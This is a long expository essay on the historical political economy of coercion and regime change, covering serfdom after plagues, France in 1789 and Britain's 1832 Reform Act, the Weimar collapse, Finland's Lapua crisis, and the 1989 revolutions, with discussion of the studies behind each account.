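The model also allows for a worker who escapes one coercive employer and is caught by another. His alternatives therefore depend on how all employers behave, and in this sense the model includes the power of lords as a class, which was Brenner's subject. But it treats the cost of coercion as given, so it does not explain why some lords had the courts and governments on their side.

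Evidence from eastern Europe mostly supports Domar's effect. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, compared 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, in 1757. Villages with more land per worker owed more forced labour, although the effect was weaker where land was more abundant.

Raster went further and estimated the causal effect of plague deaths on coercion in Estonia, where deaths varied greatly even between neighbouring estates. The plague of 1710 to 1712 killed an estimated 57 percent of Estonians. He measured coercion from registers of the days of labour each household owed for its land. By 1732 serfs owed an average of about 27 days' work a week for each haken, a unit of roughly six hectares. The typical household held half a haken, so its members and any labourers they hired had to supply nearly 14 days' work a week. Among estates in the same parish, one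 that had lost half its people demanded about 4 more days a week per haken than one that had lost none. A second estimate, based on recorded plague deaths, is about 9 more days but is much less precise. For two earlier plagues the increases were far smaller, and Raster had to infer the deaths from changes in population.

### Plague deaths and German politics

Gingerich and Vogler asked whether the severity of a plague determines if serfdom survives. They argue that after a mild plague, lords can agree not to take one another's workers and have the means to police the serfs who remain. After a severe one, each lord has so much to gain from taking others' workers that the agreement collapses and free labour emerges. They expected the consequences to last, because free peasants would acquire land, elect town councils and grow used to disagreeing with their lords.

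They tested this in Germany, where the plague devastated much of the west and southwest but largely spared the east. They scored the exposure of each of 397 electoral districts by adding up the death rates of recorded outbreaks, counting nearby ones more heavily, and compared the scores with results from the German Empire's first election, in 1871. The Conservative Party, which defended the landed aristocracy, won about 15 percent of the vote in a district of average exposure. In a district one standard deviation more exposed, which is a moderately large difference, its share was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. More exposed districts also had more equal landholdings. In July 1932, when the Nazi Party won about 37 percent nationally, its share was 3 to 9 points lower in counties one standard deviation more exposed.

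The last of these elections took place almost six centuries after the plague, and eastern Germany differed from the west in many other ways, including its later settlement and its large estates producing grain for export. Gingerich and Vogler adjusted for trade routes, rivers, ports and earlier urban density, and their results held up under many further checks, including one for Prussian rule, but they could adjust only for differences that had been measured. They also looked at a period closer to the plague and found that, among 325 towns, those more exposed to it were more likely to introduce elections for local office between 1300 and 1500. With a full set of controls, only 86 towns remained, and the result was weaker in some versions of the analysis.

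Estonia is evidence against the idea that the size of the population loss decided what happened to serfdom. A plague there was as deadly as the worst estimates for 1348, yet lords demanded more labour afterwards. The German-speaking lords belonged to a minority of 3 or 4 percent of the population, controlled access to the towns and sent back one another's runaways, so a serf who fled had almost nowhere to go. In England, the Statute of Labourers was meant to hold workers in place, but landowners kept hiring them away from their neighbours. Eastern Germany is a weaker comparison, because many places there lost few people in the first plague. Still, the evidence from Estonia and Bohemia makes it hard to believe that a shortage of labour alone freed anyone. The shortage gave lords reason both to compete for peasants and to coerce them, and which they did depended on whether they could act together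 and whether their workers could leave.

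## France in 1789 and Britain in 1832

In the 1780s the king of France came to need taxpayers and lenders as badly as English lords had needed tenants after the plague. Louis XVI was in theory an absolute monarch, with no parliament to pass his laws, but by the end of July 1789 an elected assembly controlled his taxes and most of the soldiers stationed in his capital had changed sides. Britain had a crisis between 1830 and 1832, which frightened many people who remembered France. It kept its monarchy, reformed Parliament and gave more people the vote.

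### A king who could not raise taxes

Both countries had borrowed to pay for a century of wars. According to *Macroeconomic Features of the French Revolution*, France lost three of four wars between 1688 and 1788 and repeatedly defaulted on its debts, while Britain never defaulted. After 1688 the British Parliament raised enough tax in peacetime to pay for its war debts. French kings found it harder to raise taxes because nobles and clergy were exempt from the main direct tax, and the parlements, high courts whose judges owned their posts, could refuse to register new taxes. Velde and Weir, in *The Financial Market and Government Debt Policy in France, 1746–1793*, trace the crown's persistent risk of default to these obstacles.

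In 1786 the finance minister, Calonne, told the king that the state was close to bankruptcy. Interest took half of the annual budget, the military a quarter, and the royal family and court only 6 percent, according to Macmillan's *Breakdown of the Old Order*. Spending also exceeded revenue by about a quarter, so the usual figures for 1788 put debt service at roughly 63 percent of revenue. These figures are not exact, because the historian F. Braesch pieced together part of that year's budget from official papers in 1936, as *The final budget of the Ancien Régime* (1990) explains. But no plausible correction would have allowed the king to balance the budget by cutting court spending.

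Calonne proposed a tax on all land, whoever owned it. To get around the parlements, he asked 144 handpicked notables to endorse it in 1787. They replied that they had no authority to approve any reform (World History Encyclopedia, *Assembly of Notables of 1787*), and the king dismissed Calonne. The next minister took new taxes to the Parlement of Paris, which answered that they required the consent of the Estates-General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners that had last met in 1614. When the government tried to strip the parlements of their powers in May 1788, riots broke out in several provinces. By August the treasury was almost empty and lenders refused to lend more. The king called the Estates-General for the following May, and a week later the treasury suspended part of its payments.

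With each refusal, the king lost power to people whose money or consent he needed. The notables and judges could refuse because he could not make a new tax legitimate without them. Once lenders stopped lending, he could no longer wait and had to give an elected body a say over the revenue he depended on.

### The Assembly and the soldiers

The deputies of the Third Estate, who represented everyone except clergy and nobles, refused to meet as a separate chamber that the other two chambers could outvote. On 17 June 1789 they named themselves the National Assembly. They declared all existing taxes illegal, allowed collection to continue only while the Assembly sat, and guaranteed the crown's debt in the nation's name. If Louis dissolved them, taxpayers would have an excuse to stop paying and his creditors would lose their best security.

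On 23 June the king offered to levy no new tax without the consent of the Estates-General, but he also annulled the decisions of 17 June. He was already ordering regiments towards Paris. The deputies could not be sure he would keep his promise once the troops arrived, which was the commitment problem again, and they refused to disperse.

The French Guards, an infantry regiment of about 3,600 men, lived in Paris and often had families and second jobs there. In late June some companies refused to act against crowds. By mid-July the king had around 20,000 other troops in and near the city, including many Swiss and German regiments. On 11 July he dismissed Jacques Necker, a finance minister whom both creditors and the crowd trusted. Three days later Parisians looking for gunpowder attacked the Bastille, a royal fortress with little more than a hundred defenders. French Guards joined the attack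 with cannon, and the commander surrendered. Several regiments camped on the other side of the city did not move, because their officers doubted the men would obey. The next day the king told the Assembly he would send the troops away.

Louis's commanders never ordered most of those regiments to fire, so nobody knows how many would have obeyed. The officers held back because they expected the men to refuse. Later that month peasants attacked manor houses and burned the records of what they owed, and on 4 August the Assembly voted to end the nobles' feudal privileges. Louis kept his title until 1792, but he could no longer enforce his own rules.

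### Skocpol and Goldstone

In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions began when a state could not meet military pressure from abroad. A government under that pressure needs more revenue, and if landowners are strong enough inside the state to block reform, its administration and army break down. Peasants then revolt where their villages are organised well enough to act together. In Prussia, by contrast, officials pushed through reforms after Napoleon defeated the country in 1806, because landowners had no national body that could stop them.

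This account explains the notables' refusal and the burning of manor houses well, but the National Assembly less well. The historian William Sewell objected that Skocpol had left out the role of ideas. The deputies could have approved the king's taxes in return for concessions, but instead they claimed to speak for a sovereign nation.

Jack Goldstone, in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), started from population growth instead. France grew from about 22 million people in the early eighteenth century to about 28 million in 1789. Food prices rose faster than wages, while taxes set in money terms lagged behind the government's costs. More sons of wealthy families competed for a limited number of offices. Goldstone multiplied measures of financial distress, rivalry among elites and popular hardship to get a single index, because he thought a bankrupt king could usually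 survive if the elite was united and the population well fed. If all three measures double, the index rises eightfold, but if any one stays near zero, the index stays low.

Local evidence gives some support to the fiscal part of both accounts. Between 1750 and 1789, the French districts in the top quarter by tax burden had more than twice as many riots as those in the bottom quarter, according to Broadstreet's *Extractive Taxation and the French Revolution*. The gap remains after adjusting for other common causes of unrest, but it is still a correlation, and those riots did not bring down the government. Both accounts explain why France was vulnerable better than they explain why the revolution began in 1789. The harvest failed in 1788, and Louis changed course repeatedly under pressure. England is also hard for Goldstone's account to explain, because its population almost doubled between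 the 1780s and 1831. The account fits only if growing industry and trade kept wages and revenue from falling too far behind.

### Riots and the Reform Act

Before 1832 at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Dunwich, a medieval port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had 232 inhabitants and two seats in the House of Commons, while Manchester and Birmingham had none. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began smashing threshing machines, which took away their winter work. They burned haystacks and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". The Swing riots spread across southern and eastern England until troops suppressed them. Courts passed about 250 death sentences but commuted most of them, and the authorities hanged 19 people and transported almost 500 to Australia.

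In November 1830 Earl Grey became prime minister at the head of the Whigs, an aristocratic party that favoured limited reform. He told the House of Lords that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In March 1831 his reform bill passed its first major vote in the Commons by 302 to 301. He called an election and won a solid majority, but that autumn the Lords rejected the bill, and rioters burned much of central Bristol. The next spring Grey resigned when the king would not create enough new lords to pass it.

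Reform societies then threatened a tax strike and urged savers to exchange their banknotes for gold, which drained the Bank of England's reserves. The Duke of Wellington, who opposed reform, failed to form a government. The king promised Grey enough new peers to pass the bill, the Tory lords gave way rather than lose their majority, and the bill became law in June 1832.

The Act moved seats from tiny boroughs to industrial towns and counties. In towns, it gave the vote to male householders with property worth £10 a year. Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, cite estimates that about 344,000 people voted in 1831 and that 410,000 to 450,000 were eligible. After the Act, the electorate was between 620,000 and 800,000, still 4 to 6 percent of the population. The farm labourers who had rioted did not get the vote.

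### Did fear win the votes?

To measure the effect of the riots, Aidt and Franck counted how many of the 2,818 recorded incidents took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They then tested whether constituencies with more riots nearby elected more Whigs (including a few Radicals) in the 1831 election, which was close to a referendum on the bill. They adjusted for each constituency's earlier support for the Whigs and for reform, its jobs, its voting rules and the influence of local patrons.

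Each additional riot was associated with a Whig share of seats about 0.47 percentage points higher. The share was 5.2 points higher in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots than in the quarter with the fewest. Whigs won 42.9 percent of English seats in 1830 and 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of this rise, although 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to two-fifths. In a second analysis, which matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, the difference was about 14 points.

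The riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, held before most of them took place, which suggests that they did not simply break out where voters were already turning against the Tories. The riots had spread by road from Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck also used walking time from Sevenoaks to estimate their effect. Walking time helps to predict how many riots a place had, and it probably had little other effect on the vote. This gives a far larger estimate, about 2.5 points per riot. Since the average constituency had 9.4 riots nearby, the total would be almost 24 points. That is more than the whole swing, which implies that the Whigs would have lost ground without the riots.

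Aidt and Franck conclude that the Whigs would not have won their majority without the violence, but this depends on the larger estimates of its effect. On the smallest estimate, the Whigs would still have won just over half of the English seats without it. There is good evidence that the riots won the Whigs votes, but how many is much less certain.

Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* finds a smaller role for fear. It compares how 466 English members voted on the reform bill in the Commons in March 1831 with the protests in their home counties. Rural violence had no detectable effect, perhaps because many members spent the winter in London. Urban violence was associated with support for the bill when considered alone, but when peaceful reform meetings and petitions were added to the analysis, only those peaceful pressures remained statistically significant.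 Members who represented landowners likely to gain influence under the new rules were 27 percentage points more likely to vote yes. The majority was one vote, so almost any of these influences could have decided the result, and its closeness is little evidence of which mattered most.

### Other reasons to share the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson regard the vote as a promise of future redistribution, made to the poor under threat of revolution. The events of 1832 support the threat better than the redistribution, since Parliament gave the vote to people with property and made poor relief harsher two years later. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters wanted to satisfy middle-class reformers to keep them from joining forces with the rioters. On that reading, the Act was still a lasting concession, but to the middle class rather than the poor. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution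 can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also triggered democratic reforms in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

An elite might also widen the vote without any threat. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico argue that a larger electorate changes how politicians win elections. A candidate who needs 51 of 100 voters can win them with jobs and pensions. If he needs 5,001 of 10,000, the same money wins only a small share of them, and he does better to promise drains or policing that benefit everyone. Members of the elite who miss out on the favours may therefore prefer a larger electorate. Lizzeri and Persico argue that public spending and political competition in nineteenth-century Britain fit this account.

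Unlike the Swing riots, this theory could explain why leading Whigs wanted reform years before the riots began. It also fits the Act's attack on boroughs that a single patron controlled. But later spending on public services is weak evidence about motives, because it would look much the same whatever had persuaded Parliament to widen the vote. The theory also doesn't explain why the Lords gave way only when the king threatened to create enough new peers to outvote them.

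Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and democratization*, focus instead on people who are getting richer but have no political rights. These people have more to lose to a government that can take their property, so they press for a share in controlling it. This describes the manufacturers of Manchester and Birmingham, and it fits the people Parliament gave the vote to better than a promise to the poor does. Ansell and Samuels's *Assessing the Relationship between Inequality and Democratization* (2015) reports that, across countries, transitions from autocracy are more common where incomes are unequal and less common where landholding is. That pattern fits their theory, but it cannot show what moved members of Parliament in 1831 or why the manufacturers succeeded that year and not ten years earlier. In Britain the demand for reform came from the towns, and the riots made it harder to put off.

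### Why Britain could concede

Around 1830 the British government, like the French before the revolution, spent about half its budget on interest, so debt alone does not distinguish the two countries. Britain could still borrow easily because lenders trusted Parliament to vote the taxes, and many taxpayers sat in Parliament or had a voice there. Grey could offer the middle class seats in an institution that already controlled revenue and law. The newcomers owned property and were too few to take over Parliament, and opponents in the Lords kept their estates and their chamber.

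Louis had no such institution to share. To give commoners a say over taxes, he had to revive an assembly that had not met for 175 years, and to fill the treasury he had to end tax exemptions that the nobles prized. By the time he made a serious offer, the National Assembly had already claimed the right to tax. He was also bringing up soldiers when he made the offer, and he withdrew them when their officers doubted they were reliable. The British government had used its troops effectively against the Swing rioters before it introduced the reform bill, so it conceded from a stronger position.

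Historians know the sequence of events in both countries but disagree about how much each cause mattered. Comparing two countries that differed in so many ways cannot settle the question. Aidt and Franck point out that the riots affected only one of the five stages at which the bill could have failed, and think reform would almost surely have come later anyway. It is also unclear how close Britain came to a confrontation in May 1832. Alexander Somerville, a private in a cavalry regiment stationed in Birmingham, wrote to a newspaper that his comrades would put down a riot but would not fight citizens demanding their rights. The army flogged him, and the bill passed before his claim was tested.

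## Germany from 1930 to 1933

By the early 1930s, Germany's parliament could no longer agree on a government, and its army doubted it could keep order. During Britain's crisis a century earlier, outsiders still wanted to join parliament and soldiers still obeyed orders. Historians call the German republic of this period the Weimar Republic, after the town where an elected assembly wrote its constitution in 1919. The constitution gave the vote to all men and women aged 20 and over. By July 1933 Germany was a one-party dictatorship under Adolf Hitler, leader of the National Socialist, or Nazi, party. Most of the steps toward dictatorship followed the constitution or appeared to.

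### Why voters moved

In 1928 about 1.4 million Germans were out of work and the Nazis won 2.6 percent of the vote. In September 1930, with the Depression under way, they won 18.3 percent and became the second-largest party in the Reichstag, the national parliament. In July 1932, with more than five million people unemployed, they won 37.3 percent and became the largest party. In November their share fell to 33.1 percent.

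The unemployed were less likely than other people to vote for Hitler, although these figures might suggest otherwise. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) estimated how each occupational group voted by combining census data with the results from 681 precincts. The ballot was secret, so King and colleagues had to work from local totals. If 700 of a precinct's 1,000 voters chose the Nazis and 400 of the 1,000 were self-employed, at least 100 of the self-employed must have voted Nazi, because only 300 voters did not. King and colleagues calculated such limits for every precinct and used a statistical model to estimate the most likely figures within them.

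Support for the Nazis was far above average among the self-employed, such as shopkeepers, craftsmen and small farmers. In Protestant areas it was also far above average among domestic workers and people who worked for their relatives. The unemployed turned more to the Communists or, in Protestant areas, to the Social Democrats, the moderate party of the left. King and colleagues explain the difference by what each group needed. A shopkeeper whose income had collapsed still had his shop, so unemployment benefits did not help him, and he feared the Communists would take his property, which the Nazis promised to protect. About 44 percent of Protestants voted Nazi, compared with only 16 percent of Catholics, whose church supported a party of its own.

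The ranking of the groups is more believable than the exact numbers. The method estimates 30 unknown figures in each precinct from 11 known totals. For July 1932 it implies that more than 90 percent of the self-employed in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi, which is hard to take literally.

Government austerity also affected the vote. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, raised taxes and cut public wages and benefits, partly to persuade foreign governments that Germany could not keep paying reparations for the First World War. Across about a thousand districts, the Nazis gained more where taxes rose and spending fell most. Where austerity was one standard deviation harsher, their vote share was roughly 2 to 5 percentage points higher, after adjusting for unemployment, wages and output.

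The banking crisis of July 1931 had a similar but smaller effect. It began with the collapse of Danatbank, which lent to firms all over the country. Across 205 municipalities, average income fell by 14 percentage points during the crisis, and by 6 to 8 points more in places that depended heavily on Danatbank. The Nazi vote in those places rose by up to 2.5 points more between September 1930 and July 1932. The bank's chairman was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda blamed him for the failure.

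Both results come from comparing places within Germany, so they leave out whatever affected the whole country at once. They explain where the Nazis did better, but account for much less of the party's national rise of 19 points.

### Government by decree

Article 48 of the constitution allowed the president to use the army and suspend civil rights if public order was in danger. He had to report such measures to the Reichstag, which could cancel them. But Article 25 allowed him to dissolve the Reichstag, provided a new election followed within 60 days. He could therefore dissolve the Reichstag if it voted to cancel a decree.

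Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used Article 48 more than a hundred times, at first mostly against armed uprisings and later for economic measures too. His successor, the retired field marshal Paul von Hindenburg, used it to support chancellors who had no majority. In July 1930 the Reichstag cancelled Brüning's first big package of cuts. Hindenburg dissolved it and reissued the cuts by decree, and the Nazis won 107 seats in the election that followed. The Social Democrats then decided that Brüning was better than whoever might replace him. In October the Reichstag voted 317 to 234 to pass over every motion of no confidence, according to the index to its official record, the Reichstagsprotokolle. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 and only 5 in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from 5 to about 60.

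In late May 1932 Hindenburg withdrew his support from Brüning and replaced him with Franz von Papen, an aristocrat with almost no party behind him. Kolb and Pyta, in *Die Staatsnotstandsplanung unter den Regierungen Papen und Schleicher*, consider this the critical change. The Reichstag had tolerated Brüning, but it would vote Papen out and cancel his decrees if it held even one normal sitting. Hindenburg could drop Papen, keep dissolving the Reichstag, or break the constitution by postponing new elections.

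Papen, who became chancellor eight months before Hitler did, wanted to do away with parliamentary democracy. According to Kolb and Pyta, he and his interior minister planned a "New State" with unequal voting rights and an upper house whose members the president would appoint for life.

### An army of 100,000

The peace treaty of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men. By the summer of 1932 the Nazis' militia, the SA, had more than 400,000. The Stahlhelm, a nationalist veterans' league, had several hundred thousand members, and the Reichsbanner, a pro-republic league dominated by the Social Democrats, claimed over a million. The Communists had fighters too, although their main paramilitary organisation had been illegal since 1929. Few of these men had more than a pistol or a club, while the army had artillery and machine guns and could have beaten any of the militias in open battle.

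The army's officers were less sure about fighting the right than the left. General Curt Liebmann took notes at the defence ministry's briefings for senior commanders, which Vogelsang published in *Neue Dokumente zur Geschichte der Reichswehr 1930-1933* (1954). In October 1930 Kurt von Schleicher, the general who handled the army's political business, told the commanders that left-wing agitation hardly affected the troops, but that younger officers believed whatever the right-wing press printed. In February 1932 the head of the army, Kurt von Hammerstein, said that all of them stood on the right. He blamed the right's leaders for the political mess, promised that the army would allow no civil war, and said it needed every rifle against foreign enemies. The generals were especially afraid of a Polish attack.

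The government tried to disarm the Nazis. In April 1932 Wilhelm Groener, who was both defence and interior minister, banned the SA. Schleicher and Hammerstein had agreed to the ban a few days earlier but then turned against it, and Groener resigned as defence minister in May. Papen lifted the ban in June to get Hitler to tolerate his government, as he hoped Hitler would. In the next few weeks, fighting between militias killed about a hundred people in Prussia alone.

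Prussia was the largest German state, with three-fifths of the country's population and a police force nearly as large as the army. A Social Democrat, Otto Braun, still led its government, although his coalition had lost its majority in April. On 20 July Papen used Article 48 to remove the Prussian ministers and put himself in charge, saying they could not keep order. Soldiers arrested the head of the Berlin police. The ministers went to court instead of resisting, and in October the judges ruled the takeover partly legal, according to Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic*, an online chronology.

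When soldiers and right-wing politicians seized Berlin in March 1920 and the army refused to fire on them, the trade unions called a general strike that defeated the coup within days. In 1932 the union leaders expected unemployed men to take the strikers' jobs if they called another general strike. The Depression had made the republic's defenders less able to win with such a strike than they had been in 1920. Nobody knows whether the Prussian police would have fought the army if Braun had asked them to.

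### The war game

The Nazis lost two million votes in the election of November 1932, but Papen still had no majority. He proposed to dissolve the Reichstag, postpone the next election past the legal limit and crush any resistance. Hindenburg was willing to keep him. On 2 December Lieutenant Colonel Eugen Ott described to the cabinet an exercise he had just run with representatives of the army's divisions. It assumed a general strike, unrest from both the Communists and the Nazis, and a threat from Poland. Ott reported that the army could not cope with all this at once. Most of the ministers already opposed Papen, and he had to leave office. Schleicher replaced him as chancellor.

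Two weeks later Schleicher explained the result to the commanders, and Liebmann took notes. The army could put down riots, Schleicher said, but he saw no answer to sabotage and passive resistance. An army cannot run the railways and power stations if the people who work there stay at home. Within days, Schleicher feared, his men would be standing in the streets with machine guns against nine-tenths of the people.

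Some historians doubt that the exercise was sincere. Weimarer Republik's *December 1932* calls the scenario unrealistic and says the exercise was really meant to show that the army had lost confidence in Papen. The exercise did deliberately assume the worst case, and it brought Schleicher to power. Vogelsang rejects the idea that it was a trick, citing Ott's later statement that representatives of all seven infantry divisions had asked him to press the same conclusion on Schleicher. Ott wrote this well after the war, but Schleicher's account to his own commanders supports it, and they were in a good position to judge that account. The generals' fear was probably both real and useful to Schleicher.

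The finding also applied only to a government as isolated as Papen's. A government with the support of the Social Democrats, the unions and the Catholic Centre Party would not have faced a general strike from the left, and might have had the police and the Reichsbanner on its side. Hindenburg and his advisers had spent two years pushing the Social Democrats out of power, so they were partly responsible for the army's weakness.

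### The bargain with Hitler

Hindenburg refused to make Hitler chancellor in August 1932. Meissner (1932), the president's chief official, notes in *Otto Meissners Protokoll des zweiten Treffens zwischen Hitler und Hindenburg* that Hitler told Papen in the corridor afterwards that events would lead to the solution he wanted anyway. By December this looked less likely. His party was losing votes and short of money, and Gregor Strasser, its second most important politician, had resigned from his posts after Schleicher tried to draw him into the government. Hitler, like Sulla before his march on Rome, had reason to act before he grew weaker. He had demanded wide powers in August, but in January 1933 he accepted a cabinet with only two other Nazis, on condition that he became chancellor and there was a new election.

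Papen, who wanted to return to power, negotiated with Hitler from 4 January 1933. Schleicher still had no majority in the Reichstag, so he asked Hindenburg to dissolve it and postpone the election, the same plan of Papen's that he had helped to stop in December. Hindenburg refused and Schleicher resigned. On 30 January Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor.

The army's reluctance had closed off one alternative to Hitler, but others remained. Meissner (1945), in *Otto Meissner, State Secretary in the Office of the Reich President*, an affidavit for the Nuremberg trials, swore that Papen had lost office because he wanted to fight the Nazis and the army would not support him. Kolb and Pyta argue that Hitler's appointment was not inevitable, and note that some constitutional lawyers of the time thought a president could keep a cabinet in office after a vote of no confidence until a workable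 replacement was available. Hindenburg could have kept Schleicher on that basis and waited. The Nazi vote was already falling and the economy had begun to recover. Hindenburg and the men around him chose Hitler because they wanted his voters for a government of the right and thought they could control him.

They had some reason to think so. Conservatives held most of the ministries, Papen was vice-chancellor, and Hindenburg commanded the army and could dismiss Hitler. In a letter of November 1932, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler lehnt Hindenburgs Vorschlag einer Konferenz ab* (1932), Hitler had assured the president that he would work with parliament and use only lawful means. But nobody could hold him to this once he controlled the means of enforcement.

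### From chancellor to dictator

Hermann Göring, one of the two other Nazi ministers, took over the Prussian interior ministry. Papen's takeover of Prussia the previous July had put the state's police under the national government's control. On 22 February Göring enrolled about 50,000 men as auxiliary policemen, mostly from the SA and its smaller companion, the SS. The militia that the army had hesitated to fight now had state authority. Hitler had already told the generals on 3 February that he would enlarge the army and leave the struggle at home to the Nazi organisations, which spared the generals the domestic fighting they had dreaded in December.

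An arsonist set fire to the Reichstag on 27 February. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press and allowed the police to hold people without trial. Police and SA men arrested thousands of Communists. In the election of 5 March, which was no longer free, the Nazis won 43.9 percent of the vote and, with their nationalist allies, 340 of 647 seats.

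Hitler then asked for the Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag for four years, even laws that departed from the constitution. Such a change needed a two-thirds majority, and in a full house the government would have been 92 votes short. When the Reichstag voted on 23 March, SA men filled the building, and none of the 81 Communist deputies could attend because they were in prison, in hiding or abroad. The bill passed by 444 votes to 94, a majority of more than two-thirds even counting the absent members. The Catholic parties and the small liberal ones supplied the missing votes, some deputies out of fear and others because Hitler had promised to respect the churches and the president's rights. Only the Social Democrats voted against. By mid-July every party except the Nazis had dissolved or been banned.

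The conservatives kept one check on Hitler, President Hindenburg's command of the army, until Hindenburg died in August 1934. Hitler then took over the presidency, and the soldiers swore an oath to him by name.

### How Finland survived

Finland's democracy survived a similar threat, and its government did not have overwhelming force either. The Lapua movement, which began among anti-communist farmers in 1929, kidnapped opponents and drove some of them to the Soviet border. Its pressure helped get Communist activity outlawed in 1930 and helped make the conservative Pehr Evind Svinhufvud president in 1931. In February 1932 armed supporters gathered at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki, and demanded a new government. Many of them belonged to the Civil Guard, a volunteer force of about 100,000, much larger than the peacetime army.

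President Svinhufvud owed the movement a good deal, but he ordered the army to defend the capital. On 2 March he spoke on the radio, told the guardsmen to go home and promised that only the leaders would face punishment. This gave each man a safe way out and made his comrades less likely to stay. The army's commander and the head of the Civil Guard stood by the president, and the revolt ended within days without a battle.

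The comparison with Finland supports the view that Hindenburg had a choice, but it does not prove that a firm order would have worked in Germany. Finland's far right never won much more than 8 percent of the vote, the Depression was milder there, and the army did not also have to expect a Communist rising. Svinhufvud's government later banned the Lapua movement under one of the laws that the movement had demanded against the Communists.

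## Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, 1989 to 1991

The German generals of 1932 doubted that they could beat all their possible enemies at once, but the communist governments of Eastern Europe had no such worry at the start of 1989. Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania had large armies and experienced secret police, and no private army opposed them. Within twelve months the ruling party in each country had lost power or promised free elections. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

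### Moscow stops guaranteeing its allies

These governments had always relied on Soviet forces as well as their own. The Kremlin had largely imposed communist rule on the region after the Second World War, according to *Empire Falls* in The Nation, and it sent troops when that rule was in danger. In June 1953 half a million East Germans joined a revolt, and Soviet tanks crushed it. Soviet forces also crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and, with several allies, the Prague Spring in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Anyone considering rebellion had to expect a fight with the Soviet army even if local soldiers refused to shoot.

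Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, removed that threat in stages. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that every country had the right to choose its own system, and announced that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. In July 1989 he ruled out force even between allies. By then Poland had already tested his commitment. Its government had agreed to elections in which the opposition could compete for 35 percent of the seats in the lower house and all the seats in a new senate. In the voting on 4 and 18 June, the trade union Solidarity won every lower-house seat open to it and 99 of the 100 senate seats. By September Poland had a non-communist prime minister, and the Soviet troops stationed there had not intervened.

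Money was one reason for the change. Oil and gas earned more than half of the Soviet Union's hard currency, and the price of a barrel fell from about $28 in 1985 to about $14 in 1986, after Saudi Arabia decided to pump more. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms after the Soviet collapse, argued that Moscow then needed Western loans to buy grain and could not expect to get them if it shot demonstrators. Among its allies, Poland owed the West about $40 billion and Hungary about $20 billion. In October 1989 East Germany's planning chief told his colleagues that they would have to cut living standards by 25 to 30 percent just to stop the debt from growing, and that this would make the country ungovernable.

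Debt does not explain which governments fell, however. Romania had paid off its foreign debt by the spring of 1989, causing its people terrible hardship, and Czechoslovakia owed fairly little. Nor did lower oil income force Gorbachev to hold back, because the Soviet Union could still have afforded to send tanks into Leipzig or Prague. Another leader might have done so, and some people in Moscow wanted one. *Now out of Never* (Kuran 1991) suggests that if events had moved more slowly, Soviet conservatives might have had time to remove Gorbachev and order the army into action.

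### Opinions that people kept to themselves

The withdrawal of the Soviet guarantee made rebellion less dangerous, but it cannot explain why the result surprised almost everyone. Four months after the Berlin Wall opened, a polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

The economist Timur Kuran had worked out an explanation before any of this happened. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes what people privately want from what they say in public. A person who publicly supports the government benefits from siding with the majority, but if she privately dislikes the government, she also suffers from having to lie. She joins the opposition only when she expects it to be large enough that joining would leave her better off than continuing to lie. The more she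 dislikes the government, the smaller the opposition needs to be. Kuran calls this kind of lying preference falsification. It misleads the secret police, foreign observers and other citizens who are also hiding their dislike of the government.

Two countries can therefore look equally calm but differ greatly in their potential for revolution. In two of Kuran's examples, everybody supports the government in public. In the first, if people came to expect 70 percent to side with the opposition, only 20 percent actually would. Expectations would then fall, and the opposition would shrink back to nothing. In the second, if people came to expect an opposition of slightly more than 20 percent, more than 20 percent would find it worthwhile to switch. Their switching would bring in others until nobody publicly supported the government. Kuran measures the potential for revolution as the size of the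 change minus the size of the jump in expectations needed to start it. The first country scores 0 and the second 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

A model published by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978 shows how small a difference may decide whether a protest spreads. Suppose that ten people each have a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before they will join. If the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the first person protests alone, because everyone else needs at least two others to go first. If the second person's threshold is 1 instead of 2, she joins the first, the two of them are enough for the third person, and so on until all ten are protesting. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, so even a perfect opinion poll would have shown almost no difference between the two groups.

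A protest spreads to everyone only if, at every size along the way, more people are willing to take part than have already joined. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, questioned whether real crowds are this fragile. They simulated groups of 100 whose members sometimes joined slightly before or after their thresholds were reached. A little of this randomness carried protests past gaps that would otherwise have stopped them, which made the results more predictable. It could also start a protest in a group where nobody was willing to go first. A missing person with a threshold of 1 therefore matters less than the example suggests, at least in a large group.

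In Kuran's model, rising discontent makes a revolution possible but never starts one by itself, because even people who hate the government stay quiet while they expect to be alone. Something else has to make speaking out less risky or change what people expect of one another. In 1989 Gorbachev did both, and the Polish and Hungarian reforms showed people in neighbouring countries that Moscow would not react.

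The theory's weakness is that nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, so it is consistent with both a country that stays calm and one that has a revolution. Kuran accepts this and predicts that revolutions will keep surprising people.

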